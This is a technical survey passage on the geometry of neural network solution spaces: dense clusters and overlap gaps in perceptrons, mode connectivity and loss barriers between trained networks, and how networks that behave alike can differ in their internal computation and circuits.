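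These algorithms can succeed because not all solutions are isolated. A tiny minority lie in dense clusters. To find them theoretically, physicists use the local entropy of a solution $\tilde w$,

$$S(\tilde w,d)=\frac1N\ln\mathcal N(\tilde w,d),$$

where $\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)$ is the number of solutions that differ from $\tilde w$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. For a typical solution this number is zero when $d$ is small. In a dense cluster, the local entropy is positive and close to its maximum, $-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d)$, which counts all weight settings at that distance. With 10,000 weights and $d=0.01$, there are about $10^{242}$ of them.

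Sampling solutions uniformly would miss the clusters, so the calculation weights each solution by $\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)^y$. At $y=0$ all solutions count equally and the typical ones dominate. Raising $y$ shifts the weight to solutions with more neighbours. Monasson and Zecchina's method of counting cells similarly raises each cell's volume to a power.

Searching for solutions with a large margin also leads to the clusters. Reversing 1% of the weights changes each weighted sum, divided by $\sqrt N$, by about 0.2, so most patterns with a margin above 0.2 stay correct. Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues report in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) that solutions with more margin than the problem requires always have exponentially many other solutions nearby.

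At loads up to about 0.77, the local entropy around the best-connected solutions rises steadily with distance until the distance at which most solutions lie. Above 0.77, it first rises, then dips. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the conjecture that the densest clusters are connected below this load and break into separate pieces above it. No known algorithm finds the solutions that exist between 0.77 and the capacity of 0.833. For a network with 10,000 weights, this range would be roughly 7,700 to 8,330 training patterns. Stojnic obtains a similar threshold, 0.7764, with a different method, but that calculation's link to algorithms is also a conjecture.

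When a binary teacher supplies the labels, the clusters break up at about 1.1, while solutions other than the teacher exist up to 1.25. Zecchina and Perrupato also describe a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and binary output weights. As hidden units are added to this network with the training set fixed, isolated solutions and separate clusters appear first, and the dense clusters merge only later. None of the algorithms tested could fit the training set before the clusters merged.

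### Do algorithms avoid isolated solutions?

In simulations, algorithms usually find solutions in dense clusters, and the margins and errors on new inputs of these solutions differ from those calculated for typical solutions. A proof now supports this for stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the training patterns change slightly. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. If the algorithm nearly always finds some solution, the probability that this solution is isolated goes to zero.

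The proof compares two slightly different training sets. If the algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, its outputs for the two sets would be close together, and a small neighbourhood of the first output would usually contain exactly one solution for the second set. The proof splits this neighbourhood into two parts that are about equally likely to contain a solution. If there were usually only one solution, a solution in one part would make a solution in the other less likely. This cannot happen, because weight settings that are close together tend to succeed or fail together. If $s$ is the probability that the neighbourhood contains an isolated solution, then $2s^2/9\le 1-s$, which gives the limit of 0.842.

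Combined with strong freezing, this means that a stable algorithm that nearly always succeeds must find atypical solutions, at least for normally distributed inputs. Kim and Roche's algorithm is one example. Gong and colleagues expect several newer algorithms to be stable too, but have not proved it. Abbe, Li and Sly had already proved that, at small loads, a suitable algorithm finds solutions in a huge cluster connected by single reversals. Gong and Li's theorem implies that this cluster contains only a vanishing share of all solutions.

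### Which overlap gap blocks an algorithm

Two typical solutions of the binary perceptron are never close together, so it has an overlap gap at every positive load. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* reports the conjecture that the stronger overlap gap property, which also covers atypical solutions, holds only above a load of about 0.77.

The stronger property blocks stable algorithms. Suppose no two solutions have an overlap between $q_1$ and $q_2$. We run a stable algorithm on one training set, then gradually replace the patterns with unrelated ones, rerunning the algorithm after each small change. The output's overlap with the original solution starts near 1 and falls below $q_1$ by the time every pattern has been replaced. Since the output moves only slightly at each step, the overlap must at some point lie between $q_1$ and $q_2$. Two solutions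 cannot have such an overlap, so the algorithm must fail to find a solution at some step.

A proof along these lines compares solutions for two different but related training sets, so an overlap gap within one training set is not enough. The proof must also show that no such pair of solutions has an overlap in the gap, and that solutions for unrelated training sets have a low overlap.

The argument fails if only typical solutions have an overlap gap, since the algorithm may output atypical solutions whose overlaps lie in the gap. One example is a single unit with continuous weights and a negative margin. Incremental approximate message passing provably reaches capacity in this model wherever typical overlaps have no gap. At some very negative margins there is a gap, but adding random patterns or demanding a stricter margin can remove it. Any solution to this harder problem also solves the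 original one. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi use this method to show that parts of the gapped region are solvable.

The overlap gap property can also apply to larger groups of solutions. For the symmetric binary perceptron with the standard limit of 1 on the size of the scaled sums, the capacity is about 1.816. According to *Ultrametric OGP* (Stojnic, 2026), the property must have set in by a load of 1.71 for pairs, 1.667 for triples, and about 1.622 for groups arranged in a two-level hierarchy. The local-entropy calculation predicts that the clusters break up at about 1.58. The last two values are close enough to support the idea that both calculations locate the same barrier, but the difference between them leaves this uncertain.

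A problem can have even the stronger property and still be solved by a fast algorithm, as researchers have shown for a version of the shortest-path problem. Problems whose typical solutions are isolated can also be easy. For example, Gaussian elimination solves random systems of linear equations over two values even when their solutions are frozen.

### Continuous weights behave differently

Baldassi and colleagues applied the local-entropy calculation to the single unit with a negative margin. They calculated that, at a margin of −0.5, the dense region breaks up at a load of about 4.2, below the capacity of about 4.7. Stochastic gradient descent and an algorithm designed to seek dense clusters both passed this threshold, although no known algorithm passes this kind of threshold in the binary perceptron.

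With continuous weights, even typical solutions have others around them at every distance, up to capacity. The solutions that remain after the dense region breaks up are therefore not isolated, and an algorithm can still find solutions. The calculated threshold may also be inaccurate, because the calculation assumes replica symmetry, which may be broken there, but Baldassi and colleagues expect the error to be small when the margin is close to zero.

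They also concluded that algorithms seemed to reach capacity, but they had only an approximate upper estimate of it. Measured against the more exact values of Annesi and colleagues, gradient descent stops short of capacity. At a margin of −0.5, it begins to fail a few percent below capacity, and its success rate drops more sharply in larger networks.

### Gradient descent on a ReLU tree

Annesi and colleagues ran a similar test on a multilayer ReLU tree with 100 hidden units and 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 inputs. They trained it on random labels with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises wrong answers heavily and correct ones less as their margin grows. After each step they restored the weights to their fixed lengths. They counted a run as a failure if the network still made errors after 100,000 passes through the data. The success rate fell at loads below the full-symmetry-breaking capacity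 of 2.65, and the drop was again sharper in larger networks.

Gradient descent appears to favour highly atypical solutions and to fail when it can no longer reach them, even though other solutions still exist. Typical solutions of this network have no overlap gap near capacity, so such a gap cannot explain the failure.

The evidence that the solutions are atypical comes mainly from the single unit. At a margin of −0.5 and a load of 3, Baldassi and colleagues found that solutions reached by stochastic gradient descent had the local entropy predicted for minima of the cross-entropy loss. For a single unit, this loss is convex if the length of the weight vector can vary. At loads above 2 in a large network, it has one minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches it from any starting point. The training data and the loss therefore determine which solution gradient descent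 approaches, so that solution is not a random sample from all the solutions.

Gradient descent on the single unit fails because its path to the loss's only minimum contains no solution, although solutions exist elsewhere. It cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, since the loss has no other minima. At the same margin, the distribution of overlaps between typical solutions has no gap, so incremental approximate message passing should reach capacity. The shortfall at this margin is therefore a weakness of gradient descent with this loss and doesn't show that the problem is hard for every algorithm.

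For the ReLU tree, at least three other explanations remain:

- **Too little time.** Training usually slows down near capacity, and the single-unit runs had up to two million passes, twenty times as many. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded later.
- **Small hidden units.** The capacity of 2.65 assumes far more inputs than hidden units, but here each unit had only 10, 20 or 40 inputs. Fixing the length of its weight vector removes one direction of movement per unit, which is a tenth of all directions in the smallest networks and a fortieth in the largest. The capacity of the networks tested may therefore be somewhat lower.
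- **Local minima.** The loss of a ReLU tree is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck for ordinary reasons, whether or not the nearby solutions are typical.

The sharper drop in larger networks makes random variation between small training sets an unlikely cause. The other three explanations could all produce a sharp drop, so it does not distinguish between them. One could test the inference directly by measuring the local entropy of the trained trees as the load approaches the point of failure, and by checking whether longer runs or a different loss move that point. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm would get closer to capacity.

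### What symmetry breaking predicts about training

In the examples so far, algorithms do not begin to fail where replica symmetry breaking sets in, so it does not appear to make training hard.

| Case | Typical solutions | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit, continuous weights, zero margin | One convex piece, one overlap | Succeed up to capacity |
| Binary perceptron, load below about 0.77 | Isolated, one overlap | The best ones succeed over nearly the whole range |
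| Binary perceptron, load 0.77 to 0.833 | Isolated, one overlap | No known algorithm succeeds |
| Single unit, margin −0.5, load above 4.2 | Never isolated, a continuum of overlaps | Succeed until close to capacity |
| Nishiyama and Ohzeki's fully connected ReLU networks, load 0.9 to 2.5 | Symmetry broken | Gradient descent succeeds |

In the binary perceptron, typical solutions look the same on both sides of the threshold at 0.77. The threshold cannot be detected from their overlap distribution because it depends on a vanishingly small fraction of solutions.

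The replica calculation predicts the capacity, above which no algorithm can find a solution. For a single unit with a negative margin, continuous replica symmetry breaking without an overlap gap guarantees that a fast algorithm exists.

The arrangement of typical solutions matters more for an algorithm that must sample all solutions with equal probability than for one that only has to find a solution. El Alaoui and Gamarnik proved that no stable algorithm can sample this way, even approximately, for the symmetric binary perceptron at any positive load. It can therefore be easy to find one solution even when sampling a typical one is hard. Predicting where gradient descent fails in a multilayer network would require describing the particular solutions it tends to reach, given its loss and starting weights.

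## Low-loss paths between trained networks

Networks trained in practice do not seem to lie in separate regions. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and found curved paths between the trained networks along which the loss stayed low. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a low-loss solution reached by training.

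Draxler's method starts with a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained ones. Each intermediate network moves downhill in loss at right angles to the chain, as if springs tied it to its neighbours. Where the loss between two neighbours is still too high, the method inserts another network. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) used this method on image classifiers and found that the loss along the path was often lower than at the ends.

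The straight line itself is usually much worse. The standard measure is the loss barrier between two weight settings $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$,

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big\{L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)-\lambda L(\theta_B)\Big\}.$$

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the evidence for curved low-loss paths to generative and contrastive models. It also notes that the loss at the midpoint of the straight line between two trained networks is often much higher than at the ends. The loss does stay low along the straight line when the two networks shared the early part of their training.

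In 2021 and 2022 Entezari and colleagues proposed that the order of the hidden units causes the barrier, and that if two networks are wide enough, reordering the units of one can leave almost no barrier on the straight line to the other. Ainsworth and colleagues then wrote algorithms that look for such a reordering, for example by making the two sets of weights as close as possible, and found nearly barrier-free lines between very wide networks. If the conjecture held for all trained networks, only the order of their hidden units would separate them.

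### Which networks obey the conjecture

Width was essential in the early experiments. Ainsworth's method needed a ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier, at 32 times its usual width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that at the usual width and twice that width, the barriers between ResNet-20 networks remain large even after matching.

At very large widths, matching may not be necessary. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of independently trained networks with and without matching. They used three pairs of networks for each entry in the table, so the differences between the columns are rough estimates.

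| Network and dataset | Width multiplier | Accuracy lost at the midpoint, unmatched | Accuracy lost, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 points | none |
| Plain network, Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Ito and colleagues explain this by the low rank of the trained weights. The weights of one network barely respond to the hidden activity of the other, so the averaged network carries both sets of signals side by side. Each layer halves them. In layer $\ell$ the averaged network outputs

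$$f_\ell\Big(x;\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\Big)\approx 2^{-\ell}\big[f_\ell(x;\theta_A)+f_\ell(x;\theta_B)\big],$$

and its final answer is that of an ensemble, a pair of networks that vote together. The predicted class survives the halving but the confidence does not. In a plain network with ten layers, the output is 512 times smaller than the average of the two originals. The raw loss at the midpoint therefore stays high, and the barrier disappears only after one rescales the output. With weaker weight decay (the pull of the weights towards zero during training), the rank rises and the effect is lost.

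Reordering neurons is not the only way to change the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind language models, without changing its output. For instance, one can rotate a hidden vector and undo the rotation in the next weight matrix. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) includes such changes when matching networks and reports the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers and GPT-2 models. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports straight paths between models that send each input to a few of many subnetworks, once the subnetworks are also matched.

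Another test is to prevent the exchange of hidden units by fixing some weights at random values that are the same in every training run, which makes the units distinguishable. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analyse when independent runs then give the same unit the same role, so that the loss stays low along a straight line between the trained networks without matching their units first. Large fixed weights help, but they also limit what the network can learn, which could by itself make the solutions more alike.

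The method can fail if the data vary in only a few directions, because different units can then still replace each other with little increase in loss. With $m$ units and $k$ directions, the guaranteed difference between the fixed parts of any two units scales as $\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k}$. For 1,000 units, the factor $m^{-2/k}$ is one millionth if $k=1$ and 0.87 if $k=100$.

Even when networks B and C can each be reordered to match network A, the line from B to C may still have a barrier. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) argue in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that existing evidence does not support the stronger claim that a single reordering of each network works for all the others. We therefore cannot conclude that all trained networks, suitably reordered, lie in one convex valley.

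### Exchanging two units with the help of a spare

A curved path between reordered copies is much easier to find than a straight one. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that one spare hidden unit is enough. Consider a two-layer network with adjustable output weights,

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,g(w_i\cdot x),$$

and suppose that two units, with weights $(w_1,a_1)$ and $(w_2,a_2)$, already fit the data. A third unit has output weight 0, so its incoming weights $w'$ have no effect. The following steps exchange the first two units.

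| Step | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $w_1,\ a_1$ | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w',\ 0$ |
| 1. Move C's incoming weights to $w_1$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_1,\ 0$ |
| 2. Shift output weight from A to C | $w_1,\ 0$ | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ |
| 3. Move A's incoming weights to $w_2$ | $w_2,\ 0$ | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ |
| 4. Shift output weight from B to A | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_2,\ 0$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ |
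| 5. Move B's incoming weights to $w_1$ | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_1,\ 0$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ |
| 6. Shift output weight from C to B | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ | $w_1,\ 0$ |
| 7. Move C's incoming weights back to $w'$ | $w_2,\ a_2$ | $w_1,\ a_1$ | $w',\ 0$ |

In the odd steps, the moving unit has no influence on the output. In the even steps, two units have the same incoming weights and therefore the same activity, so only the sum of their output weights matters. Halfway through step 2, for example, A and C each have output weight $a_1/2$. The network computes the same function throughout, so the barrier is exactly zero.

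The weight settings that compute this function form 12 flat pieces joined in a ring. In six of them one unit is switched off, and in the other six two units share their incoming weights. The exchanged copy lies opposite the start, so both routes around the ring to it are equally long.

With several hidden layers, one extra unit per layer connects all copies of a solution that differ only in the order of their hidden units. Şimşek and colleagues assume that the smallest network that fits the data has only one solution, apart from reordering. Random labels at low load violate this assumption because they allow many different solutions. The construction still connects the copies of each solution, but it does not show whether paths exist between different solutions.

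A connected set of solutions can still be hard to reach. When a teacher network with four hidden units supplied the labels, student networks with five hidden units reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starting points, even though the extra unit connects all the copies of the solution. Students with 45 hidden units reached zero loss consistently.

In linear networks, which have no activation function, reordering hidden units can make it possible to connect two disconnected solutions, even without spare units. If fitting the data requires every weight matrix to be invertible, no determinant can change sign along a path of solutions, so solutions whose determinants differ in sign are disconnected. Exchanging two hidden units in a layer reverses the signs of the determinants of the weight matrices before and after it. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025)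 proves that, with at least two hidden units per layer, a path joins any solution to a reordered version of any other.

### When all the best solutions form one piece

The simplest ReLU network needs exactly one spare unit for low-loss paths to connect its solutions. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, consider a network with a single input, no bias and a squared loss. A unit with a positive incoming weight responds only to positive inputs, and one with a negative weight only to negative inputs. If the data include both positive and negative inputs, and fitting them requires a nonzero slope on each side of zero, the network needs a unit of each type.

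With two units, no path of optimal solutions joins the two possible arrangements, because neither incoming weight can pass through zero. With three or more units, the set of optimal solutions is connected. Weight decay does not raise the number of units needed for this, but it does reduce the dimension of the set, from 198 to 98 in a network with 100 units.

*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) covers two-layer ReLU networks with any number of inputs, one output, weight decay and a strictly convex loss. As the width grows, the optimal solutions change from isolated points to a mixture of points and larger pieces, and finally to a single piece. With $n$ training patterns, $n+1$ hidden units are always enough for the solutions to form a single piece.

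In their smallest example, the inputs are $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, both with target 1, and the units have biases. With a weight decay of 0.1, one optimal network has a single unit that ignores the input, so its output is 0.95 everywhere. Another has two units, each active on only one of the patterns:

$$f(x)=\frac{0.95}{4}\Big[(1+\sqrt3\,x)_+ +(1-\sqrt3\,x)_+\Big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Both networks output 0.95 on the two patterns, at the same cost in weight decay. At width 2, no path of optimal solutions joins them. At width 3, all three units fit into the network together, and one can fade out the first while fading in the other two. The fit and the cost stay constant throughout.

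The choice of optimiser further restricts the solutions. With weight decay $\lambda$, AdamW, a widely used optimiser, settles on solutions with no weight larger than $1/\lambda$. The newer Muon instead limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch its input. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, prove that the solutions that satisfy either restriction form a connected set in a wide enough two-layer ReLU network that fits its data exactly.

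For Muon, a width of $4P$ is enough, where $P$ is the number of ways a hidden unit can split the patterns into those that activate it and those that don't. For 100 patterns with ten inputs in general position, Cover's counting formula puts this width at about 15 trillion hidden units, so the theorem is of little use for networks of ordinary size.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a narrow network in which AdamW and Muon reach different components, with a provable loss barrier between them. In GPT-2 models, however, they found low-loss paths even between networks trained with different optimisers, although the straight line between unmatched models had a substantial barrier.

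Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, studies how fast the barrier on the best path between two networks shrinks with width, when both networks have loss at or below a given level. The proof assumes one hidden layer, incoming weight vectors of length at most 1, a penalty on the sizes of the output weights, and a convex loss with bounded slope, which includes cross-entropy but excludes squared loss. For $d\ge2$ inputs and width $m$, the barrier between nearly optimal networks is at most of order $m^{-1/(d+1)}$. With ten inputs, halving this bound takes 2,048 times as many hidden units. With one input, the barrier is exactly zero at width 4 or more.

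The barriers in Baturin's experiments were far smaller than this slow rate suggests. For 720 pairs of networks with one, two or four inputs and widths from 16 to 128, the loss along the better of two constructed paths never rose more than 0.000017 above the chosen level. Along the straight line between the two networks, it typically rose by 0.048.

### How this fits with broken replica symmetry

Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in load. The theorem with $n+1$ hidden units requires more hidden units than training patterns. The replica calculations assume far more inputs than hidden units and a number of patterns proportional to the number of weights, so the patterns far outnumber the hidden units. No large network meets both sets of conditions at a fixed load.

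Practical networks often have low loads and are trained on labels that follow a rule. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which gives a load of 0.19 examples per weight. At 32 times the width, the load is about 0.0002. The solution set of a sign-unit committee provably has a single component below a load of $2/K$. Low load does not guarantee straight low-loss paths, since the ResNet-20 at its usual width still has large barriers after matching.

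Broken replica symmetry does not rule out low-loss paths. For example, Zambon and colleagues found an error-free path between two trained ReLU trees at a load of 1.8, slightly above the calculated onset of symmetry breaking at 1.72. This evidence is limited because each hidden unit had only 20 inputs and the load was close to the threshold.

The difference between sign units and continuous units matters less than it first seems. In a parity machine, the product decoder keeps the cells apart no matter how many spare units there are. With adjustable output weights, the seven steps above also work for sign units, because a unit with output weight zero can change sign without affecting the output. The replica calculations leave out these paths because they fix the output weights for both kinds of unit. It is still an open question whether continuous units make paths more common in networks with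 fixed output weights.

Networks on a low-loss path may also misclassify some patterns, while the solution space includes only networks that classify every pattern correctly. A misclassified pattern has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, because the network assigns the right class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.01 on 50,000 images therefore allows up to about 720 errors. Allowing errors could connect regions of the solution space that are otherwise separate. This is only a plausible explanation, since the spare-unit path and Zambon's path do not depend on errors.

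There is better evidence that the existence of a low-loss path depends on which solutions it joins. The experiments join solutions found by training, which may not be typical. Ito and colleagues found that weakening the weight decay alone eliminated the straight low-loss paths, so those paths depend on special properties of the trained weights. Their experiment does not show whether curved paths also depend on those properties.

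Di Carlo and colleagues found that the loss curves more sharply away from the two ends of a low-loss path between trained networks. They then placed networks partway along the path and continued training, allowing movement only along it. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, both of which make training noisier. For pairs of networks that had shared the start of their training, the barrier in curvature remained after the barrier in loss had disappeared.

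Differences in volume explain the drift. When a particle moves at random in a narrow valley whose curvature across the path is $g$, the chance of finding it at a given point is proportional to $1/\sqrt g$ (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the square root). If the curvature doubles in 1,000 directions at once, that point becomes $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, times less likely. A path can thus connect two solutions even though random sampling would practically never find it, like a thin tube between two balls in many dimensions. The noise in real training is more complicated, so this is an analogy, not a calculation of the Gardner volume.

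### The hidden units can change their work along the way

A path shows that one solution can be deformed into another without raising the loss, but the two solutions may still work differently. In the example by Kim and colleagues, one network has a unit that is active on both patterns, and the other has a separate unit for each. At width 3, a path of equally good solutions joins these networks. They agree on the training data, but at an input of 0 they output 0.95 and 0.475, and at an input of 10 they output 0.95 and about 4.35.

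A low-loss path can also join two solutions in any network wide enough to hold both side by side. The first solution occupies half of the hidden units and the second occupies the other half, and the output weights are gradually shifted from one half to the other. With a convex loss, the loss along the path never exceeds that of the worse solution. By the end, the output depends on entirely different hidden units, which need not resemble the original ones.

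Two networks can have a low barrier between them even if units in the same position have different functions. Ito and colleagues shuffled the hidden units of very wide networks at random before averaging the networks, and the averaged networks kept their high accuracy. A straight low-loss path after matching therefore does not show that corresponding units have nearly the same weights.

Kiss and colleagues found a further sign that matched networks differ. They took ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width and moved the weights of each a tenth of the way towards those of a matched partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving the weights the same relative distance towards a random point had no effect. This small gain suggests that the partner had learned something the first network lacked.

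## Same behaviour, different internal computation

Two training runs rarely end at the same weights, even after one network's hidden units are reordered to match the other's. Different weights do not by themselves show that the networks work differently. Some networks differ inside but compute the same function on every possible input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Others, such as committee machines from different regions of the solution space, agree on the training data but compute different functions, and new inputs can reveal the difference.

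### One function, many hidden codes

Linear networks show most clearly how one function can have several internals. A two-layer linear network has hidden activity $h=W_1x$ and output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activity but leaves the output the same for every input. Here are two networks that both copy a two-number input to the output:

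$$W_1^A=W_2^A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1^B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2^B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-10\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

In network A, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden activities at right angles. In network B, the cosine between the two activities is 0.995, so they are nearly parallel. Network B needs large output weights to separate them, which makes it more sensitive to noise in its weights. With a little random noise added to all the weights, the expected squared error on these two inputs is about 51 times as large in B as in A.

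Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described every solution with the lowest possible training error in such networks. Most of these solutions leave the hidden activity so free that the table of similarities between inputs, $H^TH$, says little about the task. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, however, the expected loss grows with

$$\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2 ,$$

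where $X$ contains the training inputs. All solutions that minimise this sum have the same similarity table, which the training data determine. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does a demand for good performance on new data. Both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, so they can't favour one way of splitting it over another.

The same team trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its hidden activity on 1,024 training images so that a plot of the activities showed two elephants. Every training image kept its predicted class, though the network's outputs on other inputs may have changed. They also altered the similarity table without changing the network's output on any input, by rescaling or duplicating hidden units or adding idle ones.

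The researchers constructed these odd networks on purpose. The original network, trained from small initial weights, had hidden activity that reflected the digit classes. The possible differences between solutions are therefore weak evidence of how much trained networks actually differ.

### What each comparison leaves out

Researchers often compare hidden layers by correlating their similarity tables. Another method uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from the other's. The two methods give different results for networks A and B. An invertible linear map turns one hidden layer into the other, so the networks are equivalent under regression, but their similarity tables look very different.

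In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the regression score depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function. If a hidden layer keeps irrelevant information about the input, its activity can be used to predict the activity of many other networks, including ones that compute different functions.

Researchers can also look for circuits, which are small sets of components that suffice for a task, or compare the networks' outputs on new inputs. Each method misses some differences between networks.

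| Comparison | Differences it ignores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity tables | Order of the units, rotations | Whether the output depends on the activity compared |
| Linear prediction | Any invertible linear change | Which features are strong and which are faint |
| Circuits | Anything outside the circuit | Other circuits in the same network that also suffice |
| Outputs on new inputs | Everything inside the network | Disagreement on inputs that nobody tests |

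Disagreement on new inputs has several definitions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two networks in a set give different predictions. This number rises as the set grows. If ten networks are each wrong on a different 1% of inputs, any two of them disagree on 2%, but the ambiguity is 10%.

### Recurrent networks trained on the same task

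A recurrent network feeds its hidden activity back into itself at every time step. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 of these networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from velocities. Each group contained 50 networks that started from different random weights and stopped training at about the same error.

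The researchers compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights. They compared behaviour by measuring how much the error varied between networks when a trial, or the delay within it, lasted twice as long as in training. They compared dynamics by fitting a linear rule to how each network's activity changed from step to step, then comparing the rules after the rotation or reflection that best aligned them. They compared weights by measuring the distance between the recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

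| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The result for larger networks holds when the strength of feature learning stays fixed. This strength is how much training reshapes the hidden units' responses instead of relying on their initial random responses.

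Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to distance between computations. Harder tasks spread the weights further apart but make the dynamics more alike. Some of the weight distance may also come from symmetry rather than from a difference in computation. These networks use tanh units, so flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, as reordering the units does. Reordering does not undo these sign flips, and a network with 128 units has $2^{128}$ versions that differ only in their signs. The comparison of dynamics does not have this problem, because it allows reflections.

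*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted networks with identical training settings by a simplified description of their dynamics and found a handful of classes of solution. Ordinary training may also miss some kinds of solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised each new network if its activity could be linearly predicted from that of earlier networks. The resulting networks stored information in continually changing activity rather than in activity that settled into fixed patterns. Some did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions that were not part of training.

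### How many components carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, counted the components that carry an answer. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" and should continue with "Ann". The researchers also ran the model on a version in which Ann is the repeated name, so the right answer is "Tom". They then copied the outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between words) from the second run into the first. The circuit size is the smallest number of heads whose copied outputs make the model switch its answer more than 90% of the time. For recurrent networks, they did the same with hidden units.

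| Networks | Accuracy | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks tracking the parity of a bit sequence | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture | 98.9–99.8% | 3 heads in GPT-2 small, 2 in each of the others |
| Ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m | 91–99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three; the smallest set found in the last run had 5 |

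Exchanging units cannot explain these differences, because it does not change the size of a set. The threshold explains some of them, since success rates of 89.9% and 90.1% fall on either side of it and so give different sizes. But the best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one Pythia run and on 23.6% in another, a gap far too large for the threshold to explain. This share also changed within a single run, falling from a peak of 93% to 29% between step 20,000 and the end of training, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

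Two models can use different numbers of heads and still implement the same algorithm. For example, three heads in one model may together compute what a single head computes in another.

A single network can also contain many circuits that compute the same function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every subnetwork and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could read each circuit as a combination of logic gates in 536 ways that fitted its activity, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one network. As they widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

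These explanations describe fixed weights, so they don't show how many solutions training produces. They do make it harder to compare networks. If a search finds different circuits in two trained networks, it might have been able to find both circuits in either one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a subnetwork that could do the name task with all other connections switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

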